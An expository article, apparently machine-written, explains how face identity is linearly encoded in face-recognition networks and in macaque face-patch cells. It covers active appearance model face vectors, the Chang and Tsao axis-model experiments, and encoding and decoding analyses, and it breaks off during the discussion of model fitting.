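# Linear encoding and decoding of face identity in face-recognition networks, compared with the axis model of monkey face cells

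## Networks, face cells and the question of a linear code

A face-recognition network is a computer program, built from layers of artificial neurons, that learns from labelled photographs to tell people apart by their faces. In monkeys and humans, patches of the temporal lobe contain many neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers can record how a single artificial or biological neuron responds to a face and ask which properties of the face determine the response.

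Suppose that a short list of numbers, the face vector, describes each face by features such as its width, the distance between its eyes and the darkness of its skin. The activity of a network unit or face cell might be a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, which is a linear relation. If so, anyone who has the weights can predict the activity that a new face will evoke, and with recordings from enough units or cells can often work backwards from the activity to the face.

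### From image to identity

Researchers have compared convolutional neural networks with the primate brain more often than any other kind of network. These networks take an image as a grid of pixel values and process it through a series of layers of artificial neurons, called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's response. In the convolutional layers, which come first, each unit takes input from a small region of the layer below, and the same weights repeat across the whole image, so a detector for a dark edge works wherever the edge falls. Pooling steps between these layers typically keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The last few layers are usually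 fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from the entire layer below.

*Face representation by deep learning* (Dong, Sun and Hu, 2019) examined six networks. One of them, VGG-Face, has 13 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, followed by a classification layer with one unit for each person in the training photographs. Training adjusts the weights throughout the network until the unit for the person shown tends to give the highest value.

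Identification means saying whose face a photograph shows. The classification layer does this directly, but only for people in the training set. According to *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021), engineers identify anyone else by removing that layer and comparing the responses of a layer beneath it, often by a measure of distance. They assign a new photograph to the person whose stored photograph evoked the most similar responses. Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Dong and colleagues treat the responses to each photograph as a point, measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the points, and count the pair as a match if the distance is below a threshold. Verification needs no retraining for a new set of people, so it is a more general test of what the responses contain.

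*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) describes representations that expand in the early layers of a network and then pass through a bottleneck near the top, where the compact code for identity holds up well when the viewpoint changes. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, found that such a code also contains information about sex and head orientation. They gave 22,357 images of 3,531 people to a network whose penultimate layer has 512 units. From those 512 responses, a linear classifier told male from female faces in 91.1 percent of cases, and a linear regression estimated how far the head was turned to within 7.35 degrees.

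Parde and colleagues also measured how much of this information each unit carries. Differences between people accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the average unit's responses. Some of that would arise by chance, since sorting 22,357 random numbers into 3,531 groups would account for about 16 percent of the variance. Gender accounted for less than half a percent, and viewpoint for even less. Identification held up well when they removed units at random. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, accuracy was 0.95 with 16 units and 0.72 with two.

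Identity, gender and viewpoint all contributed to every unit's response. They were separable only along certain directions, or weighted combinations of units, in the 512-dimensional response space. Parde and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret such a code from the responses of single units. A linear account is still possible, because a unit can have an exact and simple relation to the face vector even if it doesn't represent a nameable feature.

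### Face patches in the macaque

Primates rely on the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a large region of the temporal lobe, to recognise objects. In macaques, functional brain imaging shows several small areas within it, called face patches, that respond much more to faces than to other things. Once a scan has located a patch, experimenters can use an electrode to record from single cells in it. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that the middle face patch consists almost entirely of face-selective cells.

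The patches form a sequence from the back of the temporal lobe towards the front. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, summarise what changes along the way:

- In PL (posterior lateral), cells respond to parts of faces.
- In ML/MF (middle lateral and middle fundus), they respond to whole faces, but in a way that depends on the view of the head.
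- In AL (anterior lateral), they still depend on the view but respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profile.
- In AM (anterior medial), they distinguish one person from another across views.

The delay between a face appearing and the response also grows in this order. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from ML/MF and AM because earlier work had placed AM above ML/MF and suggested that AM is the final output stage of face processing in IT cortex.

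Like this arrangement, a convolutional network is a series of stages that each combine weighted sums with a nonlinearity, although it lacks the recurrent connections of the primate visual system. The two are similar enough that it is worth asking the same question about a cell in AM and a unit near the top of a network.

### Face space and three ways to use it

In *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*, Valentine (1991) proposed that people encode each face as a point in a multidimensional space whose dimensions serve to tell faces apart. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2016) identifies this as the first clear statement of the idea. The face vector lists a face's coordinates in this space. Most later versions put the average face at the origin, so that the direction from the origin to a face corresponds to its perceived identity and the distance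 to its distinctiveness (Carlin and Kriegeskorte, 2017, *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*). Moving a face farther from the origin in the same direction produces a caricature of the same person.

Under the axis model, a face cell has a preferred axis, a direction in face space, and its response depends only on how far along that direction a face lies. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) write the simplest version as *r* = **c**·**f** + *c*₀, where *r* is the response, **f** is the face vector, **c** holds the cell's weights and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives the projection of the face onto the axis, multiplied by the length of **c**. Some versions then apply a simple curve to the result, for example one that levels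 off at high values. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the axis more intuitively, as pointing from stimuli that evoke weak responses towards stimuli that evoke strong ones.

Under the exemplar model, a cell has a stored face and responds less the farther the viewed face is from it. Under an average-face scheme, the response depends on the viewed face's distance from the average face, regardless of direction. Three faces in a two-dimensional face space are enough to distinguish these two models and the axis model. Suppose the axis cell prefers the first dimension and the exemplar cell's stored face is the one at (2, 0).

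| Face | Position along the preferred axis | Distance from the stored face | Distance from the average face |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The axis cell responds identically to the first two faces, however different they look, because they differ only in directions at right angles to its axis. These directions make up the cell's null space, which has 49 dimensions in the 50-dimensional face space of Chang and Tsao's experiments. Tsao stresses this point in the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017). The exemplar cell responds most to the first face, less to the second and least to the third. A cell tuned to the average face responds equally to the first face and the third, its opposite.

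The exemplar model has often appeared in an extreme form, in which each cell responds to only one or a few people. Cao (2025) treats such highly selective cells as the opposite extreme from a code in which many cells each respond to many faces. The model does not require such narrow selectivity, since a cell's response may fall off slowly with distance from its stored face. An exemplar cell can even resemble an axis cell if its stored face lies very far from the average. The surfaces of equal distance around that face are then almost flat across the region where ordinary faces lie, so the cell's response changes along little more than one direction. An experiment to distinguish the two models therefore has to vary faces within the supposed null space and limit how extreme the stored face may be.

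The average-face scheme also has support from recordings. *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Leopold, Bondar and Giese, 2006) argued for it using single-cell data. Esposito (2025) describes later work in which face-patch cells fired least for the average face and more for faces further from it in either direction, giving a V-shaped curve. Esposito counts Chang and Tsao's results as evidence for the same scheme, but the response patterns differ. A cell whose response rises steadily along one axis fires less for a face on the far side of the average than for the average itself, whereas a cell with a V-shaped curve fires more.

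### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts responses from the properties of a stimulus, and a decoding model estimates those properties from the responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe both kinds of model for brain recordings. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same terms to networks, where decoding models are often called probes.

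For a whole layer, the linear encoding model is **r** = T**f** + **b**. The vector **r** lists the responses of all the units, **b** lists their constants, and the matrix T has one row of weights for each unit. If the layer has 512 units and **f** describes each face with 50 numbers, T has 512 rows and 50 columns. Researchers fit the weights on some faces and test them on others. A common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in responses to the new faces that the model predicts.

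If the equation held exactly and T could be inverted to recover **f**, decoding would follow from encoding. For example, suppose a face space has only two dimensions, width *w* and skin tone *s*, and two units have responses *w* + *s* and *w* − *s*. Half the sum of the responses gives *w* and half the difference gives *s*, so both the encoding and decoding models succeed. If the second unit's response were instead 2*w* + 2*s*, the encoding model would still predict both units perfectly, but faces at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would evoke the same pair of responses, and no decoder could tell them apart. Decoding therefore requires units whose axes differ enough to span the face space.

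Conversely, a linear decoder can recover face information from units that the encoding model explains poorly. Suppose that the first unit responds with *w* + *l* and the second with *l* alone, where *l* is the brightness of the lighting, independent of the face and with nine times the variance of *w*. The face vector then explains 10 percent of the variance in the first unit and none in the second, but subtracting the second response from the first recovers *w* exactly. Subtracting the responses of another such pair could recover *s*. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give a similar example from brain imaging, in which a decoder puts a large weight on a measurement that contains only noise because this cancels the noise in another measurement. Faces can therefore be reconstructed well from units whose responses mostly vary with something else.

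Successful linear decoding shows that the information is present in an easily usable form, since a downstream cell or unit could extract it with a weighted sum. But even this conclusion depends on how the decoder is tested. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder could use signals from the retina to separate one photograph of a cat from one of a dog, and only success with new cats and dogs would point to a code for the categories. They add that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation.

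In a commentary on the monkey study *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) ask whether a 50-dimensional space built from pictures of round fruit would have given a different result. Answering that requires a control experiment. They also argue that decoding may succeed even from cells that play no important part in recognising individuals. A good linear fit cannot settle this second objection, because it concerns what the cells are for.

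### Why a linear result would be surprising

A chain of linear steps is itself linear, however long it is. Networks include ReLU and pooling steps so that the whole network is not linear, and a common explanation of their success is that they build up complex features through many such steps. Chang and Tsao cite a similar earlier suggestion about the brain, that the many stages between the retina and IT cortex might rule out any simple, explicit model of IT cells.

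The proposed linear relation between the network's responses and the face vector is only partly surprising. The face vector is not a linear function of the pixels. For example, as an eye slides steadily to one side, a given pixel jumps from skin to eyelid to white. A network whose units follow the face vector linearly would therefore have used its layers to undo that nonlinearity. Some linearity is also to be expected near the top, because the classification layer scores each person by a weighted sum of the responses beneath it, so training favours responses that weighted sums can separate. But people can be separated this way even if the responses do not vary linearly with shape and appearance. Finally, faces resemble one another, and any smooth function is roughly linear over a small enough range. The quality of the linear fit and the range of faces it covers therefore matter more than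 whether some linear trend exists.

Chang and Tsao found an axis code in face cells, in which each cell's firing rate depends on the projection of the face onto a single axis. Dong and colleagues found that a linear model, but not the axis model, fits the units in the higher layers of face-recognition networks, even though a linear model of one unit is also a projection onto one axis.

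## Turning face images into 50-number vectors

The face vectors in both the monkey and network experiments came from the active appearance model (AAM), a computer-vision method from the late 1990s. It describes a face by its shape and its appearance. Shape is the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw. Appearance is the pattern of brightness across the skin and features after a program has moved every face's landmarks to the same positions.

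The choice of method matters because a response can be linear in one set of coordinates and nonlinear in another. For example, a response proportional to the distance between the eyes is linear in that distance but not in its square.

### From a photograph to a face vector

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks by hand on frontal photographs of 200 people from the FEI face database. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, so the shape of a face is a list of 116 numbers. They normalised the positions in each face to the same mean and variance, which removes differences in the face's size and its position in the picture. They then averaged the normalised positions over all 200 faces to get the average shape.

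They then smoothly warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average shape, so that a given pixel showed roughly the same part of the face in every picture. They also normalised the mean and variance of the brightness values to remove differences in overall exposure and contrast. This left 17,304 numbers per face.

Such long lists are redundant because their entries vary together. For example, if one corner of the mouth is low, the other usually is too, so a plot of the two heights for many faces shows a narrow diagonal cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. This is the first principal component, and here it corresponds to both corners moving up or down together. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and corresponds to a tilted mouth. Most of the difference between faces lies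 along the first component, so one number can replace the two heights with little loss. The same procedure works in 116 or 17,304 dimensions, and a face's score on a component is its distance from the average face along that direction.

Chang and Tsao ran PCA separately on the landmark positions and the warped pixels, and kept the first 25 components of each. In symbols,

**s** ≈ **s**₀ + P**u** and **g** ≈ **g**₀ + Q**v**,

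where **s** lists a face's landmark positions and **g** its warped pixels, **s**₀ and **g**₀ are the averages, and the columns of P and Q are the components. The scores **u** and **v**, 25 numbers each, together make up the face vector **f**.

A program can also reverse the process and turn any 50 numbers into a face image. It starts with the average face, adds the appearance changes, then moves the landmarks to their new positions, stretching the image with them. The result looks like a photograph of a person who may not exist. When Chang and Tsao rebuilt faces from the database this way, they strongly resembled the originals.

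Few of the 50 numbers correspond to a single feature. The first shape component, for instance, changes the hairline, face width and eye height together.

### The faces that monkeys and networks saw

Dong and colleagues used the same kind of model to compare their results with the monkey data, but applied it to very different photographs.

| | Chang and Tsao | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source photographs | 200 frontal faces | Multi-PIE, LFW and part of MegaFace |
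| Landmarks | 58, placed by hand | 68, placed by software |
| Components | 25 shape, 25 appearance | 25 shape, 25 appearance |
| Faces shown | 2,000 random faces | A re-rendered version of each photograph |
| Head angle and lighting | Frontal in the main set, with little variation in lighting | Varied |
| Adjustment of the vectors | Correlations removed, shape and appearance given equal total variance | None reported |

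To make the faces shown to the monkeys, Chang and Tsao drew each of the 50 numbers at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a variance proportional to that number's variance among the 200 real faces. The real faces' numbers were also close to Gaussian, and the random vectors had about the same range of lengths as the real ones.

Numbers drawn independently still correlate slightly by chance. With 2,000 faces, a typical chance correlation between two dimensions is about 0.02, and 50 dimensions form 1,225 pairs. Chang and Tsao removed these correlations. If face width and skin tone had stayed correlated in the stimulus set, a cell sensitive only to width would have seemed sensitive to skin tone as well. Removing the correlations makes the set somewhat less realistic, because shape and appearance may well be correlated among real people.

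Landmark positions and pixel brightness have no common unit, so combining them requires choosing how much weight each gets. Chang and Tsao multiplied all the shape scores by one factor and all the appearance scores by another, so that the variances in each group added up to 0.5. The total variance is then 1, and a typical face lies at a distance of about 1 from the average face. Faces at a distance of 2 look extreme, and none of the 200 real faces were that far from the average.

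Within each group, the components still have unequal variances, and the first varies most. This affects distances between faces and biases the spike-triggered average, which estimates the preferred axis by averaging the face vectors, weighted by the responses they evoked. It doesn't affect the fit of ordinary linear regression, because halving a coordinate doubles its weight.

Dong and colleagues derived their face vectors from real photographs. They used 17,430 images from Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection, in which 249 people with neutral expressions were each photographed from seven angles, up to 45 degrees to either side, and under ten lighting conditions. They also used photographs taken in everyday conditions, testing 6,000 pairs of images from LFW and choosing 50 photographs each of 40 men and 40 women from MegaFace. They built the vectors before dividing the images into training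 and test sets, so the axes were based partly on the test faces. This probably did not inflate the results much, because they did not use the network's responses to choose the axes.

They then rendered a new image from each vector and showed the networks this image instead of the photograph. Rendering keeps only the region inside the average landmark shape, so the background, neck and hair disappear. A network may respond to a hairstyle in a photograph, and a vector of facial landmarks and skin could not predict that response. The 50 numbers determine the whole rendered image, and a trained network always responds the same way to the same image, so each unit's response is an exact function of the face vector. Apart from errors in estimating the weights, any variance that a linear model leaves unexplained must therefore come from nonlinearity. A badly placed landmark does little harm to the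 test, because the resulting face looks odd but its vector still describes it correctly.

A good fit to faces rendered by an AAM does not guarantee a good fit to photographs. Rendered faces may also favour the AAM's coordinates, since nothing else varies in the images. Han, Xing and colleagues, in *Replicating neuroscience observations on ML/MF and AM face patches*, trained a generator network on AAM-rendered faces. The network, which produces images from a small set of hidden variables, reproduced the strong linear relationship with shape and appearance that Chang and Tsao had found in face cells. Apparently, a system that learns to compress AAM faces can arrive at coordinates close to the AAM's without being given landmarks. This is less likely to explain the results of Dong and colleagues' LFW and MegaFace tests, because the networks in those tests had no additional training on rendered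 faces.

Researchers can also test network units with faces made the same way as those shown to the monkeys. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* describes such an experiment, which used faces sampled at random from a space of 25 shape and 25 appearance components derived from frontal photographs.

### What happens when the head turns

An AAM built from flat photographs has no separate number for head angle. Suppose that a landmark lies a distance *x* to the side of the axis on which the head turns and a distance *z* in front of it. After a turn through an angle θ, its horizontal position in the picture is

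*x* cos θ + *z* sin θ.

When the head turns, the tip of the nose, which has a large *z*, moves sideways, and the horizontal distance between the eyes shrinks to 71 percent of its frontal value at 45 degrees. Normalising the position and size of the face cannot undo these changes, so they appear in the model as differences in shape.

For a small turn, cos θ is close to 1 and sin θ is nearly proportional to θ. The turn then adds roughly the same pattern of shifts to every face, which a few components can capture. Chang and Tsao therefore expected small changes of view to show up in the shape dimensions. At larger angles, the width of the face is multiplied by cos θ, so the effects of identity and head angle no longer simply add. The response of a unit that tracked the true distance between someone's eyes from any view would not be a linear function of the landmark positions. A network could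 therefore fit the linear model less well because its responses change little with head angle.

Lighting raises a similar problem for appearance. A lamp on the left brightens the left cheek, and normalising overall brightness does not remove the difference between the cheeks. In Multi-PIE, head angle and light direction probably account for much of the variation in the first few components. The vectors for two photographs of one person taken from opposite sides may then be farther apart than those for two people photographed from the same side. Dong and colleagues' face vectors thus encode head angle and lighting as well as identity.

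For large head turns, Chang and Tsao instead built a second 50-dimensional space from profile photographs of the same 200 people and used linear regression to predict each person's profile coordinates from their frontal ones. They could then label a profile with the same person's frontal coordinates, so the face vector stayed the same when the head turned. They repeated this for other angles and could render each identity in nine views.

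### Other coordinates for a face

Eigenfaces, an older and simpler choice, are the principal components of the raw pixels, computed without landmarks or warping. Because different people's features do not line up, the point halfway between two eigenface vectors looks like two overlaid faces with two faint pairs of eyes, whereas the point halfway between two AAM vectors is a single face with its eyes in an intermediate position. Chang and Tsao defend their choice of AAM space on the grounds that every point in it corresponds to a realistic face, while eigenfaces are blurry. The 50 AAM numbers also predicted the responses of face cells much better than 50 eigenface scores did.

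Three-dimensional morphable models solve the problem of head angle. One of them, the Basel Face Model, was built from three-dimensional scans of 200 adults, which is a small sample. One PCA describes the surface of the head and another its colouring. Two hundred faces can differ from their average in at most 199 independent directions, and the model keeps all 199 for each part, giving 398 numbers in total. The user sets head angle and lighting separately when rendering an image, so a person's vector is the same in every view. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) used the model to make the stimuli for *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, and they note that the scanned faces are disproportionately white and relatively young.

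A network can also learn coordinates from images. A variational autoencoder passes an image through a narrow layer of units and then tries to redraw the image from the values of those units alone. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a version called the β-VAE, which starts with 50 such units. Its training maximises

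(accuracy of the redrawn image) − β × (departure of the units from independent Gaussian noise).

A large β increases the penalty on the information each unit carries, so the units that remain active tend to control separate aspects of the picture. After training on 2,100 faces, one of these networks had 11 useful units. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to choose a label for each unit, such as age or smiling, from 17 options. On average, 32 percent agreed on the most popular label, compared with 12 percent expected by chance.

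Higgins and colleagues compared the β-VAE with other coordinates on recordings from 159 cells in the face patch AM. Their score was high if the prediction of a cell's response relied mostly on a single coordinate. The β-VAE scored better than an 80-landmark AAM, the principal components of the pixels and the principal components of VGG-Face's last hidden layer. But the full set of AAM numbers explained more of the cells' responses, and a single β-VAE unit could explain more than half as much as 50 AAM numbers together for only about a tenth of the cells. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to their small set of training images, and a more suitable set at least doubled the number of useful units. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a study of the human brain, suggests a similar gap. The dimensions that such a network learned do not seem to capture fine details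 like the relative size and position of the eyes or nose.

Neither the axis model nor the linear model requires a one-to-one match between coordinates and cells. In the axis model, a preferred axis can point in any direction. In the linear model, if **h** = A**f** for some invertible matrix A, then T**f** = (TA⁻¹)**h**, so **h** predicts every response exactly as well as **f** does. Rotating the 50 AAM axes would therefore change the scores that Higgins and colleagues measured but not the explained variance. Two coordinate systems can differ in linear fit only if they contain different information or are related nonlinearly, as landmark positions and raw pixels are.

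Researchers can also use a network layer as the coordinate system, usually after reducing it with PCA. This also works for objects that have no common landmarks, and Shi and colleagues used a layer of the object-recognition network AlexNet to describe both faces and objects. Testing a layer's units against components from the same layer would be circular, because PCA selects the components that account for most of the variance in those units' responses. The AAM avoids this because its coordinates come from the images alone.

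The AAM has also performed well against network coordinates in modelling monkey face cells. *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared how well many models explain the responses of AM cells to real faces. Only CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects, matched the AAM, but only on some of the image sets. Networks trained to identify faces did poorly, partly because lighting affects their units less than it affects the cells. The AAM's appearance numbers keep some of the effects of lighting, which may be part of its advantage.

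### Do distances in these spaces match what people see?

If a face space captures how faces differ, faces that lie far apart in it should look different. Jozwik and colleagues tested this with 232 pairs of faces from the Basel Face Model, all frontal and under the same lighting. The pairs combined eight distances from the average face with eight angles between the two face vectors. Twenty-six people arranged the pairs on a large touchscreen, eight at a time, from identical at the bottom to maximally different at the top. Their judgments agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.80 between people.

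Distance in the Basel space predicted these judgments well, although an S-shaped curve fitted slightly better than a straight line (0.86 against 0.82). People were most sensitive to moderate differences and less able to grade pairs very close together or very far apart. They also often judged moderately distant faces to belong to the same person, so distance in face space is an imperfect guide to perceived identity.

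The first 50 Basel components predicted the judgments almost as well as the full set, and most of the improvement came from the first ten. This gives some support to using 50 numbers, but Jozwik and colleagues caution that later components may have had little visible effect at the resolution of their images.

They compared 16 models. VGG-Face scored highest, and an AAM was statistically indistinguishable from it. That AAM used 20 shape and 150 appearance numbers, so the result does not apply directly to the monkey and network experiments, which used 25 of each. The Basel space, networks trained on objects, and GIST (a simple summary of the edges in an image at different scales and orientations) also performed consistently well. Eigenfaces did not perform consistently well, even with 4,999 components.

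Such different models could score so similarly because their predictions correlated at 0.81 on average. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 864 participants and six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks. On random frontal faces from the Basel model, no two networks differed significantly. Differences appeared when the researchers chose pairs on which the networks disagreed, or showed the two faces of each pair at set head angles that varied between trials.

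The best network then depended on the faces. A network trained to recover the Basel model's settings from an image was among the best on Basel faces, while one trained to identify people from photographs did best on photorealistic faces. No network reached the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given how much people's judgments vary. Frontal faces drawn at random, like those in the monkeys' main stimulus set, may therefore be poorly suited to choosing between coordinate systems. Dong and colleagues claim only that the AAM provides at least one space in which a linear model can predict network responses.

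## The axis model, as measured in macaque face cells

A linear model predicts a cell's response as a weighted sum of the face vector's components, which is a projection onto one axis, so a perfect prediction would prove the axis model for that cell. No model predicts a real cell perfectly, and the unexplained part of the response could include sensitivity to changes at right angles to the axis. Chang and Tsao therefore tested for this sensitivity directly. They also measured how well the model predicted firing and how accurately they could decode the face from the firing.

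### Recording from 205 cells

Chang and Tsao used functional brain imaging to locate the face patches of two male macaques, then lowered electrodes into patches ML/MF and AM. The monkeys received juice every few seconds for keeping their eyes on a small spot and did not have to recognise anyone.

To find face cells, the experimenters first showed 16 faces and 80 other objects. They kept a cell if the difference between its average responses to faces and objects, divided by their sum, exceeded 0.33, which means it responded at least about twice as strongly to faces. One monkey supplied 51 cells from ML/MF and 64 from AM, and the other supplied 55 and 35, for a total of 106 cells from ML/MF and 99 from AM.

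The monkey then viewed 2,000 random faces, the same set for every cell. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by 150 milliseconds of grey screen, and the set ran three to five times, which takes 30 to 50 minutes. A cell's response to a face was the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) it fired between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the face appeared.

### Estimating the preferred axis

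Chang and Tsao estimated each cell's preferred axis by the spike-triggered average (STA):

**a** = Σ *r*ₙ**f**ₙ / Σ *r*ₙ,

where **f**ₙ is the vector of the *n*th face, *r*ₙ is the response to it, and the sums run over all the faces. Suppose that a cell fires eight spikes for a face at +1 on some dimension and two for a face at −1. With only these two faces, that entry of the STA is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the cell fired five spikes for each, the entry would be zero.

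If a cell follows the linear equation *r* = **c**·**f** + *c*₀ exactly, each entry of its STA equals the cell's weight on that dimension, multiplied by the variance of the faces along it and divided by the cell's average response. The STA is therefore biased towards the dimensions on which the faces vary most.

On average, a cell's response varied significantly along 6.1 of the 50 dimensions, with a range of 0 to 17 across cells. At Chang and Tsao's significance threshold, chance would produce about 0.5 such dimensions per cell.

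The average response rose steadily with a face's position along a cell's spike-triggered average (STA), from the weakest response at one extreme to the strongest at the other, with the average face in between. This held in both ML/MF and AM. Freiwald and colleagues had already used cartoon faces to show that cells in the middle face patch had mostly ramp-shaped tuning to the geometry of facial features.

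The axes of ML/MF and AM cells differed in direction. Chang and Tsao compared the length of the STA's 25 shape entries, *S*, with that of its 25 appearance entries, *A*, using the index (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *A*). The index is 1 for a cell tuned only to shape and −1 for a cell tuned only to appearance. Most ML/MF cells were tuned more to shape, and most AM cells more to appearance. Each cell's index was stable, with values computed from two halves of the face set correlating at 0.89.

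Chang and Tsao link this difference to AM's greater tolerance of changes in view, since a slight turn of the head mainly affects the shape numbers. People also recognise faces well despite many other changes in shape, such as stretching of the whole face.

### Is the response flat at right angles to the axis?

Several codes can produce a ramp in firing along one direction. For example, an exemplar cell whose stored face lies far out along the STA also fires more as faces move towards that face. The axis model predicts no change in firing along directions at right angles to the STA, whereas the exemplar model predicts a bell-shaped curve, because faces in the middle are closest to the stored face.

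For the AM cells, Chang and Tsao used only the 25 appearance dimensions. AM cells respond little to shape, so including shape could have made the curves look flat for that reason alone. For each cell, they generated 2,000 random directions at right angles to the STA, kept the 300 along which the faces varied most, and averaged the cell's tuning curves along them. They then fitted a bell curve and compared its height at 0.67 from the centre with its height at the centre.

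This analysis could detect a bump or a dip, which is enough to test the exemplar model, but it could not have detected a ramp. The STA captures the whole linear trend in the responses to the 2,000 faces, so position along any direction perpendicular to the STA has zero correlation with the response, whatever code the cell uses.

Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells to see how large a bump to expect. Each cell stored one of the 200 real faces and responded less to faces farther from the stored one. A second kind of simulated cell stored 81 pictures of one person, in nine views and nine positions, and responded according to the best match. Each simulated cell had the same noise and sparseness (how few faces it responded to) as one of the real AM cells. Both kinds had clear bell-shaped curves, whereas the real cells' curves were almost flat.

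Several further checks addressed ways in which an exemplar cell might pass for an axis cell:

- Simulated cells with extreme stored faces, twice as far from the average as a typical face, were still less flat than AM cells.
- So were simulated cells that weighted distance along some directions up to eight times as heavily as along others.
- The AM cells' curves stayed flat when the analysis covered only the part of face space to which AM cells are sensitive.
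- The preceding face made no difference to the tuning curves of the 47 cells in which Chang and Tsao could check this. Recent exposure to similar faces is therefore unlikely to have flattened them.

ML/MF cells gave the same result in the shape dimensions. The regions differ in which axes their cells use, but the form of the code appears to be the same.

Chang and Tsao also ran a more demanding test, using faces made for each cell. While still recording from an AM cell, they computed its STA from the 2,000 faces and found the direction at right angles to it along which appearance varied most. They took 12 evenly spaced positions along each of the two directions, from −1.2 to 1.2, where 1 is the average distance of a face from the average face. They made a new face for each of the 144 combinations and showed these faces to the monkey while recording from the same cell. Because both the faces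 and the responses were new, this test could have revealed a ramp as well as a bump.

In the 22 cells tested this way, the response varied strongly along the STA and hardly at all along the second direction, where the variation averaged 8.5 percent of that along the STA. Even a perfect axis cell would show some variation there, because noise makes any measured curve slightly uneven. The experiment was limited because it sampled mainly one of the null space's 49 dimensions for each cell, although that one had the most visible variation in appearance.

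### Cells that seemed to prefer individuals

Earlier recordings in AM had found cells that responded to only a few of the many people shown, at any viewing angle. These sparse cells looked like detectors for individuals, so Chang and Tsao had to explain how they could be axis cells.

Sparseness here is the square of a cell's average response divided by the average of its squared responses. A cell that responds equally to a tenth of the faces and not at all to the rest scores 0.1. Some AM cells were also sparse for the 2,000 artificial faces. Their responses along the STA stayed near zero over most of the range and then rose steeply towards one end. Responses at right angles to the STA were nearly flat in cells at every level of sparseness.

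If a cell fires only for faces more than two standard deviations above the mean on its axis, and positions follow a bell curve, it will respond to about 2.3 percent of faces. An experimenter who shows the cell photographs of 40 people will typically find that it responds to one or none of them, and if it responds to one, may conclude that it detects that person. Among 2,000 faces, the cell would respond to about 45. Those faces would share an extreme position on one axis but could differ in every other way. This also explains why some sparse cells respond to several faces with no obvious resemblance. Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, a term from colour vision for physically different lights that look the same.

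A later experiment suggests that these faces may sometimes share only a small part of the face. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, cut up photographs of ten monkeys and recombined the eyes, mouths, outer faces and bodies into realistic new images. They recorded from 208 face-selective cells in AM and a neighbouring patch, AF (anterior fundus). One AM cell responded mainly to the eyes of a single monkey, whichever face they appeared in. The choice of eyes accounted for 38 percent of the variance in its responses to combinations of eyes and mouth. The choice of mouth accounted for 2 percent, and the interaction between eyes and mouth for about the same.

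Interactions were small in most of the other cells too. This fits a weighted sum, in which each part of the face contributes independently, better than it fits the idea that anterior face cells analyse the face as a whole. Most AAM dimensions change several parts of the face at once, but a combination of them can change mainly the eyes, so a cell driven by the eyes can still have a preferred axis in that space. Waidmann and colleagues used ten versions of each part instead of a continuous range, so they did not test whether responses to the eyes formed a ramp.

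Chang and Tsao suggest that the face patches measure faces and a later stage identifies them, so the brain could still have cells for particular people. The Simons Foundation article on their work cites cells in the human medial temporal lobe, discovered in 2005, that each respond to one celebrity and probably represent the concept of that person. Combining the outputs of axis cells and applying a sharp nonlinearity would easily produce such a cell, so Chang and Tsao were more surprised to find none in the face patches. Cao reports human neurons that may link the two stages by connecting a code for facial features with memories of people.

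### How well the model predicts responses

The null-space tests concern the form of the code. To measure how much of a cell's response the axis model accounts for, Chang and Tsao fitted it from scratch, without using the STA. The predicted response was

*r* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³, where *x* = **w**·**f**.

The vector **w** holds the 50 weights that define the axis, and the cubic curve allows the response to level off or steepen. Gradient descent fitted the weights and the curve's four coefficients together, making repeated small changes to reduce the distance between predicted and actual responses to 1,900 faces.

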